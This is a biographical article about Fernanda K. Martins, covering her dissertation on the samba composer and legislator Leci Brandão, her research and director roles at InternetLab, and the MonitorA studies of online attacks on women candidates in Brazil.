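# Fernanda K. Martins: anthropologist and former director at InternetLab

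## Education and the study of Leci Brandão

Fernanda K. Martins is a Brazilian anthropologist who studies race, gender and politics. She is best known for studying online attacks against women who run for office. She did this work at InternetLab, a São Paulo research centre on law and the internet, where she rose to director. She is now Director of Strategy and Advocacy at Fundación Multitudes, a foundation in Chile.

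Martins uses two ideas from her academic training throughout that work. Brazilian anthropologists use the term *social markers of difference* for race, gender, class, generation and similar categories, and study how these act together in a person's life. *Intersectionality* is the view that forms of inequality such as racism and sexism combine and cannot be understood separately. The two terms overlap a good deal.

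Two more terms relate to her later career. *Digital rights* are human rights as they apply to the internet and digital technology, and the term also refers to the field of organisations that defend them. *Content moderation* means a platform's decisions to remove, limit, label or keep what its users post, including a decision to leave a racist insult online after a complaint.

### Training

Martins has a bachelor's degree in social sciences and a master's in social anthropology from the University of São Paulo (USP), and a doctorate in social sciences from the State University of Campinas (Unicamp). *Fernanda Kalianny Martins Sousa*, a profile by the São Paulo state research foundation FAPESP that uses her academic name, also lists a teaching qualification from Faculdade Sumaré. According to the Inter-American Dialogue's speaker biography, *Fernanda Martins*, the federal research council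 CNPq gave her a research initiation grant. FAPESP funded her master's.

USP was a good place to learn to think in terms of social markers, because its graduate programme in anthropology had set up a research line under that name and the university had a centre for the subject, NUMAS, which Martins joined. Laura Moutinho reviewed the field in her 2014 essay *Diferenças e desigualdades negociadas*, which she opened by asking how some people become "us" and others "them" (quoted in Padovani 2017). Moutinho later sat on the committee that examined Martins's dissertation, which follows one woman across several of these divisions.

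### The dissertation

Leci Brandão is a samba composer and singer who in 2010 became the second Black woman to win a seat in São Paulo's state assembly. Martins defended her study of Brandão, *A filha da Dona Lecy* (*Dona Lecy's daughter*), in 2016 under the supervision of the anthropologist Heloisa Buarque de Almeida. Martins wanted to understand how Brandão, a left-wing Black woman of humble origin, came to follow a path so different from that of her peers.

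Martins recounts much of Brandão's life in *Nesse meu Brasil todo mundo bate tambor* (2016), an article based on the same research. Brandão was born in Rio de Janeiro in 1944 and attended the Colégio Pedro II, a prestigious traditional school where she was one of very few Black pupils. She saw herself as different from her classmates both racially and socially. Music made school easier for her. She wrote a parody of a hit song for one of the slates in the student elections, and it helped the slate win.

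The death of Brandão's father in the 1960s left the family short of money, and she names racism as one reason she struggled to find a job. In 1968 she did well on a television talent show. Her employer had promised her a promotion afterwards but never gave it to her, and she went to work in a factory. A few years later she wrote to the composers' wing of Mangueira, one of Rio's samba schools, asking to join. The wing's members, about forty men, made her attend rehearsals and write sambas for a trial period. She passed, and in 1972 became the first woman in the wing. Her contract with the record company Polygram ended in 1981 because the label found her songs too critical, and she went five years without recording.

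For this account, Martins held semi-structured interviews between 2013 and 2016, following a list of topics but leaving the speaker room to digress. She also analysed Brandão's lyrics, her political speeches and the material her office in the assembly produced, then compared Brandão with other Black Brazilians who had risen socially. The concert article mentions two earlier works of this kind, Donald Pierson's *Negroes in Brazil* (1942) and Oracy Nogueira's 1992 study of the Black politician Alfredo Casemiro da Rocha. Citing the anthropologist Janaína Damaceno Gomes, another of her examiners, Martins adds that Black researchers are now writing many of these studies of Black lives themselves.

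Before Martins, Cristiane dos Santos Pereira (2010) had written a dissertation on Brandão for a master's in history at the University of Brasília. *Coisas do meu pessoal* examined race and gender in the composer's life. Pereira finished it in May 2010, some months before Brandão was elected to the assembly, so Brandão's political career had yet to be studied.

### Life on a border

Martins's main finding was that Brandão, compared with others who had risen socially, "did not let go of her social background". Social ascent often means leaving one world for another, but Brandão kept moving from her place of origin towards more central places in society, where most people came from other social classes, without choosing between them. Martins calls this position a kind of border, and Brandão established herself as an exception by living there.

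The dissertation takes its title from *A filha da Dona Lecy* (2002), a song in which Brandão credits her mother, Lecy, with her upbringing, mentioning the orange cake and the well-seasoned beans, and vows that success will never stop her being Dona Lecy's daughter. Martins finds something similar in the 1974 samba *Quero sim*, whose narrator wants the whole world's applause but also wants to keep doing what "these people" do. Martins interprets this as a refusal to leave popular origins behind.

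Brandão continued this pattern in politics. She named her assembly office "Quilombo da diversidade", after the communities that people escaping slavery founded in Brazil, and one of her aims was to bring more Black people, especially women, into institutional politics. In her first term she presented 36 bills and two proposed amendments to the state constitution. One law from that term widened the network of public bodies that could take complaints from victims of homophobia, a subject she had sung about since the 1970s. Martins sees enough continuity between Brandão's music and politics to call them a single "artistic-political career".

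Later figures partly support Martins. Silva (2025), in *Requerimento de Solicitação de concessão de titulo Honoris Causa à Leci Brandão*, proposed an honorary doctorate for Brandão at the Federal University of São Carlos. The file lists 189 projects between 2010 and 2025, most often on culture (32), health (26) and education (19). Culture and education fit Brandão's songs well, but health is not among the themes Martins identified in either the concert or the first term, so some of the record probably reflects a deputy's ordinary business more than the composer's concerns.

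### Reading one song through several markers

Martins analysed Brandão's 40-year anniversary concert at the Ibirapuera auditorium in São Paulo, studying both the lyrics and what Brandão said between songs. For each lyric, she asked whether there is an "I" in the song, whom it addresses, whether it is masculine or feminine, and what the song is about. She adapted these questions from the scholar Christopher Laferl.

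The lyrics of *Deixa, deixa* (1985), roughly "let him, let him", are mostly a list of verbs. The singer asks others to let a boy drink, smoke, gamble, dance, weep and do whatever else he likes, because any of it is better than him pulling a gun to kill us. Martins begins her interpretation with the boy's age. Many of the young musicians in the orchestra on stage came from a music programme linked to Fundação Casa, the state body that carries out court orders against adolescents who have broken the law, and she thinks Brandão was singing partly to them.

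Two of the verbs, sewing and embroidering, introduce gender because Brazilians commonly associate them with women. The verb just before them is *assumir*, to own up to something or to come out, and here the boy might be owning up only to an unmanly hobby. The same verb returns later beside the verbs for having sex and loving, where Martins reads it as coming out as something other than heterosexual. Another group of verbs (write, speak, make speeches) gives him a public voice, which reminds her of *Zé do Caroço*, Brandão's song about a community leader who addresses his favela over a loudspeaker while a television soap opera distracts everyone.

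Martins concludes that the boy in *Deixa, deixa* lives at the margins of society, whether through lack of opportunity, his sexual orientation, his social condition or other people's failure to understand his choices. She suggests that the violence in the refrain may have to do with the behaviour others impose on him and the chances he never gets. Reading several markers at once helps explain both the embroidery, which doesn't fit a song only about poverty and crime, and the gun, which doesn't fit one only about sexuality.

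Somewhat surprisingly, Martins does not discuss race in her reading of this lyric. She raises it shortly afterwards, when she turns to *Anjos da guarda* (1995), a tribute to teachers. Although the lyrics do not reveal the singer's race, Martins argues that the song's encouragement to young people carries more authority because the singer is a Black woman from a working-class background who went to a demanding school and rose socially.

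Martins also reads Brandão critically. In *Isso é fundo de quintal*, which describes a samba party and names its guests, she notices that the men play instruments, improvise verses and chip in for the drinks, while the women sing, clap or cook. The lyrics compliment Dona Ivone Lara, herself a composer and musician, but don't describe her doing anything at the party.

Some of these readings depend on a single word, and Martins hedges them accordingly. She showed several to Brandão, who never objected, but this is weak confirmation because, by Martins's account, Brandão mostly seemed to enjoy learning what her songs could stir in a listener. The concert presents a bigger difficulty, because Brandão told Martins by phone on the Monday after the show that their interviews had influenced her choice of songs. The concert still shows what Brandão thought worth singing after forty years, but it is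 not an independent check on what she had said in the interviews.

### The limits of one exceptional life

A study of one life is well suited to showing the order of events and how they came about. It can show that the school came before the job refusals, that forty men set the terms on which a woman could join them, and that a record company could halt a career for years over the content of songs. It can also disprove a general rule, as Brandão's life does for the idea that Black Brazilians rise only by leaving their origins behind.

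The study does not show how often this happens or what caused Brandão's success. Martins compared only people who had risen, and other Black women may have stayed just as close to where they came from and not succeeded. The border describes where Brandão stood, but the evidence does not establish that standing there helped her, so it does not support reading the border as advice. The interviews are also limited because they record Brandão's memories of her own life, and she won re-election in 2014, partway through them. Martins could compare Brandão's account with lyrics, speeches and office documents, but most of these also came from Brandão or her staff.

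### The book and work in education

Gota published the dissertation as a book, *A filha da Dona Lecy*. In *Leci Brandão turns 80 as if stepping into a samba circle*, a newspaper column for the composer's birthday, Djamila Ribeiro (2025) wrote that she had learned from Martins's thesis about Brandão's love for her father, Antônio Francisco da Silva. He was a hospital civil servant who liked samba, choro and opera. He is easy to overlook because the book's title and the best-known tributes focus on Brandão's mother.

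Martins has also taught programmes on racial, ethnic and gender inequality to children, adolescents and adults, according to the Inter-American Dialogue. She has worked as a consultant for UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency; Plan International, a charity for children's rights and equality for girls; and Projeto Guri, which teaches music to children and teenagers at some 370 centres across São Paulo state, a few of them tied to Fundação Casa. The young musicians who played behind Brandão at the anniversary concert were Projeto Guri pupils.

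## From research coordinator to director, and the move to Fundación Multitudes

InternetLab is an independent, non-profit research centre on human rights and digital technology that has worked in São Paulo since 2014. According to its website, its staff do social and legal research that they hope will inform the public and shape policy. It does not work as a consultancy or a law firm.

In 2021, for example, the federal government was preparing to restrict what social media platforms could remove. InternetLab published a paper arguing that content moderation is not the same as censorship, partly because minority groups need moderation to take part in online debate on equal terms. The government went ahead with a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect before Congress votes on it, and InternetLab then took its research to the Supreme Court. InternetLab describes these events in its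 2021 annual report.

The organisation had 20 staff at the end of 2022, including four directors and five heads of research, according to InternetLab (2024). Each head ran one area: privacy and surveillance, freedom of expression, information and politics, culture and knowledge, or inequalities and identities.

### Head of Inequalities and Identities

Martins was working at InternetLab by 2020. InternetLab's *Annual Report* (2022) lists her as head of Inequalities and Identities that year but does not give the month she joined. Natália Neris is on the same list with the same title, and an earlier staff list (InternetLab, 2022) shows that Neris had already led the area in 2016 and 2017. The two probably did not share the job, because 2020 looks like a year of handovers. Freedom of expression and communication also had two heads each listed in 2020 and one each in 2021, and InternetLab's directors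 described 2020 as a year of major staff renewal.

The area suited Martins's training. InternetLab described it in the vocabulary she had used to study Leci Brandão. Researchers were to examine how social markers of difference, here including region and disability, affect the way people take up technology. They were to take an intersectional perspective on topics ranging from internet access and privacy to biased algorithms and online activism.

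Much of the work under Martins concerned online attacks. It included MonitorA, the observatory of attacks on election candidates that InternetLab runs with the magazine AzMina, and studies of abuse against journalists and of racism cases in the courts. Some of the work was closer to her earlier teaching, such as the workshops the area held in 2020 with young people from the outskirts of cities. The participants discussed why hate speech against women seems normal and designed projects to counter it. The International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public agency, paid for the workshops as part of a larger project with the Indian organisation IT for Change.

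In 2021 the area also produced a guide to diversity and inclusion for digital rights groups, *Roteiro diversidade e inclusão no campo dos direitos digitais*. InternetLab wrote it with eight organisations and two individual researchers, one of them Neris. The partners found that digital rights groups understood diversity and inclusion differently depending on their social and geographical setting, budget and staff size. A group of four people can't copy a large foundation's hiring programme, for instance, so the partners tried to pool what each had learned.

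A year earlier, InternetLab had adopted rules requiring affirmative action in hiring if women fell below 50% of staff or Black and Indigenous people fell below 30%. It also began paying for English lessons for non-white staff who represented it in public, because few people from marginalised groups in Brazil speak the language. By the end of 2022, half the team was Black, but only three of the nine directors and heads of research were. The rules therefore seem to have worked better for the staff as a whole than for senior posts, although the senior group is small.

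In 2021 the area also started a postdoctoral fellowship on who gets to produce knowledge. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, supported it through its Knowledge Equity Fund, and the foundation and InternetLab chose Stephanie Lima as the fellow. Lima studied how ideas of knowledge in Brazil reflect racial inequality, and how the arrival of more Black and Indigenous people at universities has led scholars to question those ideas. One of the results was a report by Lima, Martins and colleagues (2022), in *Desigualdades & Conhecimentos*, on the first ten years of Brazil's quota law. The law reserves places at federal universities for pupils from state schools, with a share for Black and Indigenous applicants. Lima stayed at InternetLab after the fellowship and by 2023 was in charge of advocacy and special projects.

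### The new directorate

Francisco Brito Cruz and Mariana Valente ran InternetLab before the reform that made Martins a director. Brito Cruz co-founded the centre and teaches digital law at the Fundação Getúlio Vargas, according to *Francisco Brito Cruz*, a profile by the Global Network Initiative. Valente took up a professorship at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland in 2021. They also made up the general assembly, which elects the executive board and takes strategic decisions, so in effect they elected themselves.

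The reform added three outsiders to the assembly: João Brant, a researcher on communication policy; Silvana Bahia, who created a project to bring Black and Indigenous women into technology; and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor who specialises in data protection. The assembly's five members choose the executive board for three-year terms and approve its nominees for the other directorships. Three-year terms already existed in 2020, so the real change was that people who did not run InternetLab now had a majority in the assembly.

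That majority lasted about a year. Brant left around the end of 2022 for a post in the federal government, leaving the assembly with two directors and two outsiders. According to InternetLab's annual report for 2023, the assembly was still looking for new members to bring it back to five.

Under the reform, Brito Cruz became executive director, in overall charge of the organisation and with the right to nominate the other directors. Valente became associate director, supervising research and international work. Martins became a director, as did Heloisa Massaro, who had started at InternetLab as a research intern and gone on to lead the information and politics area. Their new job was to represent the organisation and help manage it while continuing to supervise research projects. Neither joined the assembly, so they had no vote on who led InternetLab.

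InternetLab gives two dates for the promotion. The governance chapter of its 2021 report dates the new directorate to 2021, but in the report's opening letter, the directors write that they announced the change that year and that the new leaders would start in 2022. The 2022 start date is more likely to be right for Martins, because the 2021 staff list still has her as head of her area and lists only Brito Cruz and Valente as directors. The 2022 report also describes that year as the first with the new board.

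Clarice Tavares, a researcher at InternetLab since at least 2020, took over Inequalities and Identities in 2022. That year Martins and Massaro got to know the organisation's partners and funders. The four directors wrote in their letter for 2022 that InternetLab needed to learn more about "trust and safety", the companies' term for the systems and staff that decide how a platform moderates and recommends posts. They saw MonitorA, a project from Martins's old area, as the start of that effort, so it had become part of the whole organisation's strategy.

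Martins became Director of Research and Development in 2023, when InternetLab redefined its two newer directorships to make it easier to set priorities and delegate. Her role emphasised interdisciplinary work, while Massaro became director of research and operations, responsible for risk, finance and legal matters. InternetLab's staff list still showed both as deputy directors. According to FAPESP's profile of Martins, which draws on her own CV, she led research projects and new methods and represented InternetLab in strategic forums. The profile also lists three years as Director of Research and Development, which probably include 2022, before she had the full title.

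### Who paid for the work

InternetLab studies technology companies and has taken money from them. Its annual reports break down its income by type of funder. The 2023 table combines foundation funding with grants passed on by other non-profits, and the remaining 11.1% that year was financial income.

| Year | Foundations and non-profits | Development agencies | Private sector |
|---|---|---|---|
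| 2020 | 70.5% | 9.8% | 19.7% |
| 2021 | 85.0% | 4.7% | 10.3% |
| 2022 | 66.7% | 21.8% | 11.5% |
| 2023 | 72.6% | 7.0% | 9.4% |

In 2021 the Ford Foundation, Luminate, the Open Society Foundations and Google gave institutional funding, which supports an organisation as a whole. Facebook was among the funders of particular projects. Google and Facebook are the only companies listed for that year, so most or all of the private tenth of the funding presumably came from them, though the reports give no breakdown by company. Twitter and WhatsApp funded projects in 2022, and TikTok did in 2023.

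These companies had a direct interest in InternetLab's work. In 2021 it took part in the debate on a bill to regulate large platforms and sent comments on two cases related to Brazil to the Oversight Board, the body Facebook's owner set up to review its moderation decisions. Funders can have influence without dictating findings, because researchers may avoid topics that could lose them a grant.

InternetLab's 2020 funding policy requires it to refuse money that comes with a requirement for party-political activity, or that people could reasonably see as favouring private interests in conflict with the public interest. It can check any new grant against these rules before accepting it. For large grants it must do so, and must involve the audit committee, whose members come from outside the association. The committee also approves the annual budget and accounts and any pay rise for the executive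 director.

The policy allows company funding, and InternetLab and its committee decide what counts as a conflict. There is at least some evidence of independence in practice. In 2020, while Google was a funder, InternetLab reported that its researchers had published an article on how automated moderation affects the speech of drag queens. They tested Perspective, a tool made by a company in the same corporate group as Google. One article is limited evidence, since we can't tell from it which studies nobody proposed. It is more reassuring that about nine-tenths of InternetLab's income in 2021 came from other sources, so losing the companies' funding would have hurt it without closing it.

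Most of that has since happened. InternetLab now lists Google, Meta (formerly Facebook) and TikTok as former funders. In 2025, only Ford and Luminate gave it institutional support, though WhatsApp, which Meta owns, still paid for project work.

### Leaving InternetLab

Martins had left InternetLab by April 2025. By then, Fundação Tide Setubal had put online an interview, *É importante a filantropia identificar a pesquisa sobre as big techs como prioridade*, whose introduction describes her as a former Director of Research and Development there. The interview took place in 2025, since it covers Meta's announcement in January of that year that it would end its US fact-checking programme. If the three years in the FAPESP profile run from early 2022, she left around the end of 2024 or the start of 2025, but this is an estimate because the profile's figure is rounded.

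InternetLab changed executive directors in the same period. Fernanda Campagnucci held the post by August 2025, when Costa (2025), in *Executive Director of InternetLab Joins Brazilian President's Advisory Council*, reported her appointment to a federal advisory body. She had led Open Knowledge Brazil until 2024, according to the Skoll Foundation's biography, *Fernanda Campagnucci*. Campagnucci and Martins are easy to confuse because they share a first name, but Martins was never executive director.

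### Fundación Multitudes

Martins moved to Fundación Multitudes, a women-led Chilean NGO founded in 2014, the same year as InternetLab. Its background is in open government more than internet law. Paulina Ibarra, its co-founder and managing director, worked with the Obama administration to launch the Open Government Partnership, an international alliance for government transparency, according to *Paulina Andrea Ibarra*, a profile by the Internet Governance Forum. In UNCAC Coalition's *Fundación Multitudes* (2022), which introduced the foundation to an anti-corruption network, Ibarra described its aim as a fairer society in which civil society takes part in policy decisions.

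The foundation's work overlaps with Martins's research on women in politics. Ibarra leads the Women's Observatory against Disinformation and Fake News, which supports women in taking part in Latin American democracy without facing violence. The observatory received an honourable mention at the 2022 World Justice Challenge, according to OECD's *Paulina Ibarra*. The foundation also does research, trains citizens and brings civil society groups together to influence policy, according to Global Network Initiative's *Fundación Multitudes*. In 2025 the foundation joined that initiative, to which InternetLab also belongs. The initiative is an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors concerned with free expression and privacy.

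Martins is Director of Strategy and Advocacy at Fundación Multitudes. At InternetLab she had mostly produced research and supervised other people's. Her job now is to get civil society groups heard in regional and global policy debates, including those on digital violence against women, and to connect researchers with policymakers across the Global South. This description comes from her conference speaker profile on Sessionize, *Fernanda K. Martins*, and such profiles tend to list areas of work but not results. Her record at Multitudes is therefore much harder to judge than her years at InternetLab, where her name is on published studies.

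Vital Voices, an American non-profit that supports women leaders, made her a fellow in 2025. Her focus areas there are equality and women's rights, and racial justice. Her fellow profile lists the same post at Multitudes, describes intersectionality as her core method, and mentions a commitment to alliances between organisations in the Global South.

In the fifth edition of *TIC, Governança da Internet, Gênero, Raça e Diversidade*, a 2026 publication from CGI.br, the committee that coordinates internet governance in Brazil, the editors thank her as a member of the editorial council. They formed the council when the series began and thank its members for their contributions at that time, so the credit is for earlier work, not a new position. Her most recent profiles still list her at Fundación Multitudes.

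## Research on online attacks against candidates and journalists

Much of the research Martins worked on at InternetLab concerns gender-based political violence, meaning threats, insults and other attacks that target women in politics because they are women and obstruct their participation. The best-known project is MonitorA, which began with the 2020 municipal elections. Its researchers collect what people write to candidates on social media, pick out the hostile messages and study what they have in common.

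*Monitora* (Gomes, Libório et al., 2021) reported on the first edition of MonitorA. Martins wrote it with Alessandra Gomes, Blenda Santos, Catharina Vilela Pereira, Jade Becari and Mariana Valente of InternetLab, and Bárbara Libório and Jamile Santana of AzMina.

*MonitorA 2022* (Araújo, Libório et al., 2023) covered the next general election and had 15 authors. Martins, Libório, Santos and Vilela returned. They were joined by Clarice Tavares from InternetLab; Ana Carolina Araújo, Lu Belin and Valkyria Rattmann from AzMina; and Julianna Granjeia and Sergio Spagnuolo from the news site Núcleo Jornalismo. Lux Ferreira studied TikTok as a consultant, and Camila Tsuzuki, Nathália Criscito, Roberta Battisti and Samara Castro did the legal research. Apart from the TikTok and legal research, the credits don't show who did what, so particular findings can't be attributed to Martins.

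| Edition | Whom it followed | Platforms | Martins's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 147 women and 28 men | Twitter, Instagram, YouTube | One of 8 authors |
| 2022 | 174 women and 24 men | Twitter, Instagram, YouTube, Facebook; separate study of TikTok | One of 15 authors |
| 2024 | Mainly candidates in mayoral debates | YouTube, Telegram, Bluesky | Supervisor and one of four designers of the method |

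### How the observatory worked

The 2020 team chose candidates who varied in race, age, gender identity, sexual orientation, region and party, in keeping with the study of social markers of difference. They began in five states where InternetLab had already studied court rulings on hate speech. They then added two women from other states because both had reported attacks. Manuela d'Ávila was running for mayor of Porto Alegre, and Benedita da Silva was running in Rio de Janeiro.

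The team collected data in two phases. From 27 September to 27 October, it followed only Twitter. From 15 to 29 November, between the first vote and the runoffs, it added Instagram and YouTube. It collected no data in the last two and a half weeks before the first vote.

Each day a program downloaded the previous day's messages: tweets that mentioned a candidate's username and comments under candidates' own posts and videos. It collected about 1.6 million tweets, 632,000 Instagram comments and 50,000 YouTube comments. The team filtered these with a lexicon of terms common in sexist hate speech, compiled by the researcher Yasmin Curzi. Because people also use such terms to quote an attack or defend its target, researchers at InternetLab and AzMina read a selection of the matches and decided which were offences and whom they targeted.

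In the first month of the campaign, MonitorA collected 93,335 tweets that mentioned the candidates. The filter flagged 11% of them, or about 10,300. Among the flagged tweets with at least one like or retweet, researchers found 1,261 offences aimed at the women candidates, about 40 a day. That is 1.4% of the tweets collected and 12% of those flagged.

The magazine *Época* and several other outlets reported 11,000 offences in a month, which is close to the number of tweets the filter flagged and more than eight times the 1,261 offences that researchers confirmed. The confirmed number is an undercount, since some flagged tweets that nobody liked or shared were presumably offensive too, but the larger figure counts every flagged tweet as an attack.

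### What the attacks were about

Researchers gave each of the first month's offences one main category. Moral offences made up 42%, fatphobia 27% and attempts to discredit the candidate 18%. They classified only three tweets under racism and two under transphobia.

These small numbers are misleading because each tweet gets a single label, even if it attacks a Black woman's race, body and politics at once. That is awkward for a project committed to intersectionality. The close reading captures much that the table leaves out. Benedita da Silva received tweets that called her a pig, tied Blackness to ugliness and dismissed her as a communist. One apparent supporter tried to console her by telling her she was not Black, as if being Black were the insult. São Paulo council candidate Erika Hilton, a Black trans woman, received 432 tweets with the word "disgusting" alone.

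The percentages for the larger categories depend heavily on a few people, and a different choice of candidates could have produced quite different results. Much of the fatphobia targeted Joice Hasselmann, a candidate for mayor of São Paulo. Users called her "Peppa", after the cartoon pig, a nickname that Eduardo Bolsonaro had given her when she broke with his father, then the president. The most common insult against d'Ávila was "communist", in phrases such as "scoundrel communist". In the first four days after the November vote, she received 90% of the 415 offences against women that researchers confirmed on Twitter.

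Users also attacked politicians for their age. When the former senator Marina Silva publicly supported d'Ávila, users called Silva a "mummy" and a "turtle". They told Eduardo Suplicy, a São Paulo councillor born in 1941, to go to an old people's home.

### Telling an attack from an insult

By 2022 the team felt it had shown the problem existed, and Brazil had made gender-based political violence a crime in 2021. For the new edition, the team therefore asked which hostile comments platforms should remove, since voters need to be able to speak harshly to politicians.

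Araújo and colleagues divided hostile language into insults and attacks. An insult, such as "thief", "corrupt", "liar" or "incompetent", is disrespectful, but people use it in much the same way against any candidate. An attack, such as "hysterical", "pig", "old" or "go back to the kitchen", is meant to make the candidate seem inferior, often with terms that people have long used against marginalised groups. The researchers wanted platforms to remove attacks, but not necessarily insults.

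"You are a shame" counted as an insult, but "you are a shame to women" counted as an attack because it judged the candidate by what a woman should be. "Communist" alone counted as neither.

Nine people coded the posts. They classified the first 100 together, wrote a guide based on that discussion and kept revising it. The researchers acknowledged that results could still vary by coder. They also did not settle how to classify words like "pothead", which doesn't single out a marginalised group but might harm a rural candidate far more than a progressive one in a big city. A word-by-word rule also can't detect when a thousand insults do more damage than one attack.

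The list of terms was a rough filter for offensive tweets. MonitorA collected 62,000 tweets for 11 trans candidates, of which 6,000 contained a listed term. Coders read a random 1,000 of these and judged 82 offensive, including 18 insults. If the sample is typical, the 6,000 contained roughly 500 offensive tweets, less than 1% of all those collected.

### Women compared with men

In 2020 the team compared six women in mayoral runoffs with their male opponents, reading up to 100 of the most liked and shared offensive tweets about each candidate. Users attacked the women's looks, morals and private lives, while they called the men "worst mayor", "corrupt" and "dirty player". In Porto Alegre they called d'Ávila a hypocrite for the way she dressed, and her opponent Sebastião Melo a swindler over accusations of tax evasion.

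This is good evidence that the content differed, but little evidence about the amount, because the limit of 100 evened out the totals. The 2020 report's statement that political violence was "mostly directed towards female profiles" does not show whether the amount differed either, since the first phase followed 117 women and four men.

The 2022 study could not compare the presidential candidates Simone Tebet and Soraya Thronicke with their main male rivals, Lula and Bolsonaro, because the team lacked the computing capacity to follow the two men. It looked instead at eight men running for Congress in São Paulo. Users mocked Kim Kataguiri's Japanese ancestry and told Fernando Holiday that his right-wing views disgraced Black people. The team concluded that these men, unlike the women, were attacked for belonging to other marginalised groups rather than for their gender.

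Under the 2022 rule, the words most often used against men in 2020, such as "corrupt", count as insults, while words about a woman's body or sanity count as attacks. A comparison of attacks will therefore tend to find more against women even if both sexes receive the same amount of hostility. The rule is reasonable for measuring abuse based on group membership, but a higher count of attacks doesn't show that women get more abuse overall.

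Jarman (2026), in *Are Online Trolls Taking a Toll on Women's Political Representation*, notes that earlier studies of posts and comments found similar rates of hostile content for men and women politicians. In her study of US state legislators, women received twice as much gendered hostility as men, on top of the general hostility that both face. MonitorA's evidence fits that pattern better than it fits the claim that women receive more abuse of every kind.

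### What the counts leave out

MonitorA could not collect private messages, or comments about a candidate on other people's Instagram pages or YouTube channels. Instagram also lets candidates delete comments, so those with more campaign staff might appear to receive less abuse. The 2020 data left out Facebook because the team had the resources to collect from either Facebook or Instagram, but not both. Twitter had the most visible abuse, but these gaps make it unsafe to rank the platforms, as Gomes and colleagues acknowledged.

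A lexicon also misses abuse that contains no abusive word, such as calling a trans woman "he". It can also miss humour, which *Trajetórias interrompidas, insultos dissimulados* (2024) found people use to disguise attacks on women in politics. Ferreira saw this on TikTok, where openly violent comments were rare but users edited videos to make women look ridiculous. When Lourdes Melo, a candidate for governor of Piauí, said in a debate that public servants lived under the governor's whip, someone added the sound of a whip to the video.

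The totals also cannot show whether abuse drives women out of politics, because MonitorA counted messages during campaigns and did not follow the candidates' later careers. In *Gendered Political Violence*, a survey of women in Brazil's Congress, 90% said that such violence discourages women from taking part. However, these respondents had stayed in politics and were reporting what they believed happens to other women.

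Jarman followed 1,247 American state legislators over four election cycles and found that online hostility was not pushing women out of office. Women were less likely than men to leave because of it. She suggests that women unwilling to put up with abuse may never run, in which case a study of candidates would miss them. Brazil may differ, particularly because online threats there occur alongside shootings and physical assaults, but MonitorA can't show whether it does.

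### Recommendations and influence

The 2020 report made eight recommendations and the 2022 report thirteen. Both recommended that platforms let candidates report many messages at once, add political violence as a reporting category and publish what they remove during elections. The 2022 report also recommended that platforms watch for sudden waves of insults, write rules suited to local politics and give researchers access to data. It recommended that parties set up complaint channels, discipline members who attack women and help candidates take legal action.

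The main proposals for the authorities were specialist teams of prosecutors, a single public portal for complaints, and protective orders like those in Brazil's domestic violence law. Another proposal was to change the 2021 law on political violence to refer to gender instead of sex, so that it would clearly cover trans women.

The legal researchers had tested how that law worked. It sets a prison term of one to four years for harassing, humiliating or threatening a woman candidate or officeholder because of her sex, colour or race to hinder her campaign or her work. They searched the electoral courts for cases from the 2022 campaign and found 12. Four concerned party irregularities, such as money withheld from women candidates, and eight concerned harassment or threats, only one of them clearly online. They found no investigation from the campaign that had led to criminal proceedings. Prosecutors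 reported another 62 complaints still under investigation, so the court search captured only part of what victims had reported. The search does support the authors' criticism that the process is too slow to protect anyone during an election.

MonitorA had some influence on the law. Ângela Amin, who reported on the bill in the Chamber of Deputies, cited its 2020 data when she recommended approval. Hilton said MonitorA's figures had prompted her to track the abuse, and she sued 50 people. Thronicke used the project's findings to challenge Bolsonaro in a televised debate in 2022. InternetLab's web page for MonitorA lists the Cláudio Weber Abramo Data Journalism Award under the 2020 edition. Martins wrote an article for the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* with Valente and Libório, two of her co-authors from that edition.

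### Journalists, court rulings and the meaning of hate speech

Martins's area at InternetLab also studied abuse against journalists and found that women received more than twice as many attacks as their male colleagues. MonitorA's comparison of candidates could not support a similar claim about volume. The ratio does not isolate the effect of gender, because reporters' audience, subject and employer also affect how much abuse they receive, and a few very prominent women could raise the figure for the whole group.

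The Coalition in Defense of Journalism found that women suffered most of the attacks on the press during the 2024 municipal elections, online and offline, according to Radio Free's *CPJ, partners report uptick in targeted attacks on minority journalists* (2024). Black journalists also faced widespread racism. For example, VOA reported that Pedro Borges received racist comments after interviewing a right-wing candidate on television.

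Another study, with the Fundação Getúlio Vargas (FGV), looked at how courts treat racism. In seven states it found 77 appellate rulings on online racism and 1,450 on offline cases, so about one ruling in twenty concerned the internet. An appellate ruling exists only if someone complains, a court decides and one side appeals, and anonymous accounts make it harder to complain. The figures are therefore useful for judging access to justice, but they don't show how common online racism is or why so few cases reach the higher courts.

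The area's researchers also interviewed people about what they mean by *hate speech*, roughly expression that attacks people for belonging to a group. They concluded that it is an umbrella term for different kinds of violence, though interviews can't show how common each kind is. This matches choices made in MonitorA. Brazil has no legal definition of hate speech, although it punishes racist and some other discriminatory speech, and the 2020 team deliberately avoided ruling on whether individual tweets qualified. Two years later, the researchers used "umbrella" for both hate speech and bullying, and doubted that platforms' rules on either could cover political violence.

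### The 2024 elections and after

Martins also took part in the third MonitorA. *MonitorA* (Araújo, Branco and colleagues, 2025) lists her as its only supervisor and as one of four people who designed the method, with Tavares, Vilela and Ana Carolina Araújo. It does not credit her with research and writing. It lists her under InternetLab, although she had left before it came out.

The researchers had to change their method because X (formerly Twitter) and Meta had restricted access to their data. X charged high prices for limited access, and the Supreme Court had suspended it in Brazil during the campaign. Meta had shut the tool that researchers used for Facebook and Instagram, and the team could not get access to its replacement. YouTube remained open, so the team collected about 1.39 million comments there on mayoral debates in cities where at least one woman was running. Of these, 136,342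 contained a term from a longer lexicon.

In the state capitals analysed, women were 44.4% of the candidates and received 51.1% of the offensive comments. That gap is fairly small, but women's share of the offensive comments was above 85% in Belo Horizonte, Natal and Porto Alegre. Offensive comments about individual candidates account for much of this. In the Belo Horizonte debate, most of the 69 offensive comments targeted Duda Salabert, a trans woman, and nearly all of those mentioned her gender identity.

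InternetLab gives a more striking figure for the runoffs, where women were 15% of the candidates and received 68.2% of the offensive comments. If the 15% covers runoffs nationwide, it is a poor baseline, because MonitorA picked cities with women in the race and women would have made up a larger share of the candidates it monitored. Women probably did receive a disproportionate share of the offensive comments, but the gap looks exaggerated.

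The largest gap in the 2024 data was on race, because most Black candidates ran for city councils, while debates feature candidates for mayor. Araújo and colleagues say they could not study race and gender together in any depth, and they warn against comparing their totals with those of 2020 or 2022. The three editions therefore cannot establish a trend, but they do show a recurring pattern in what users say to women.

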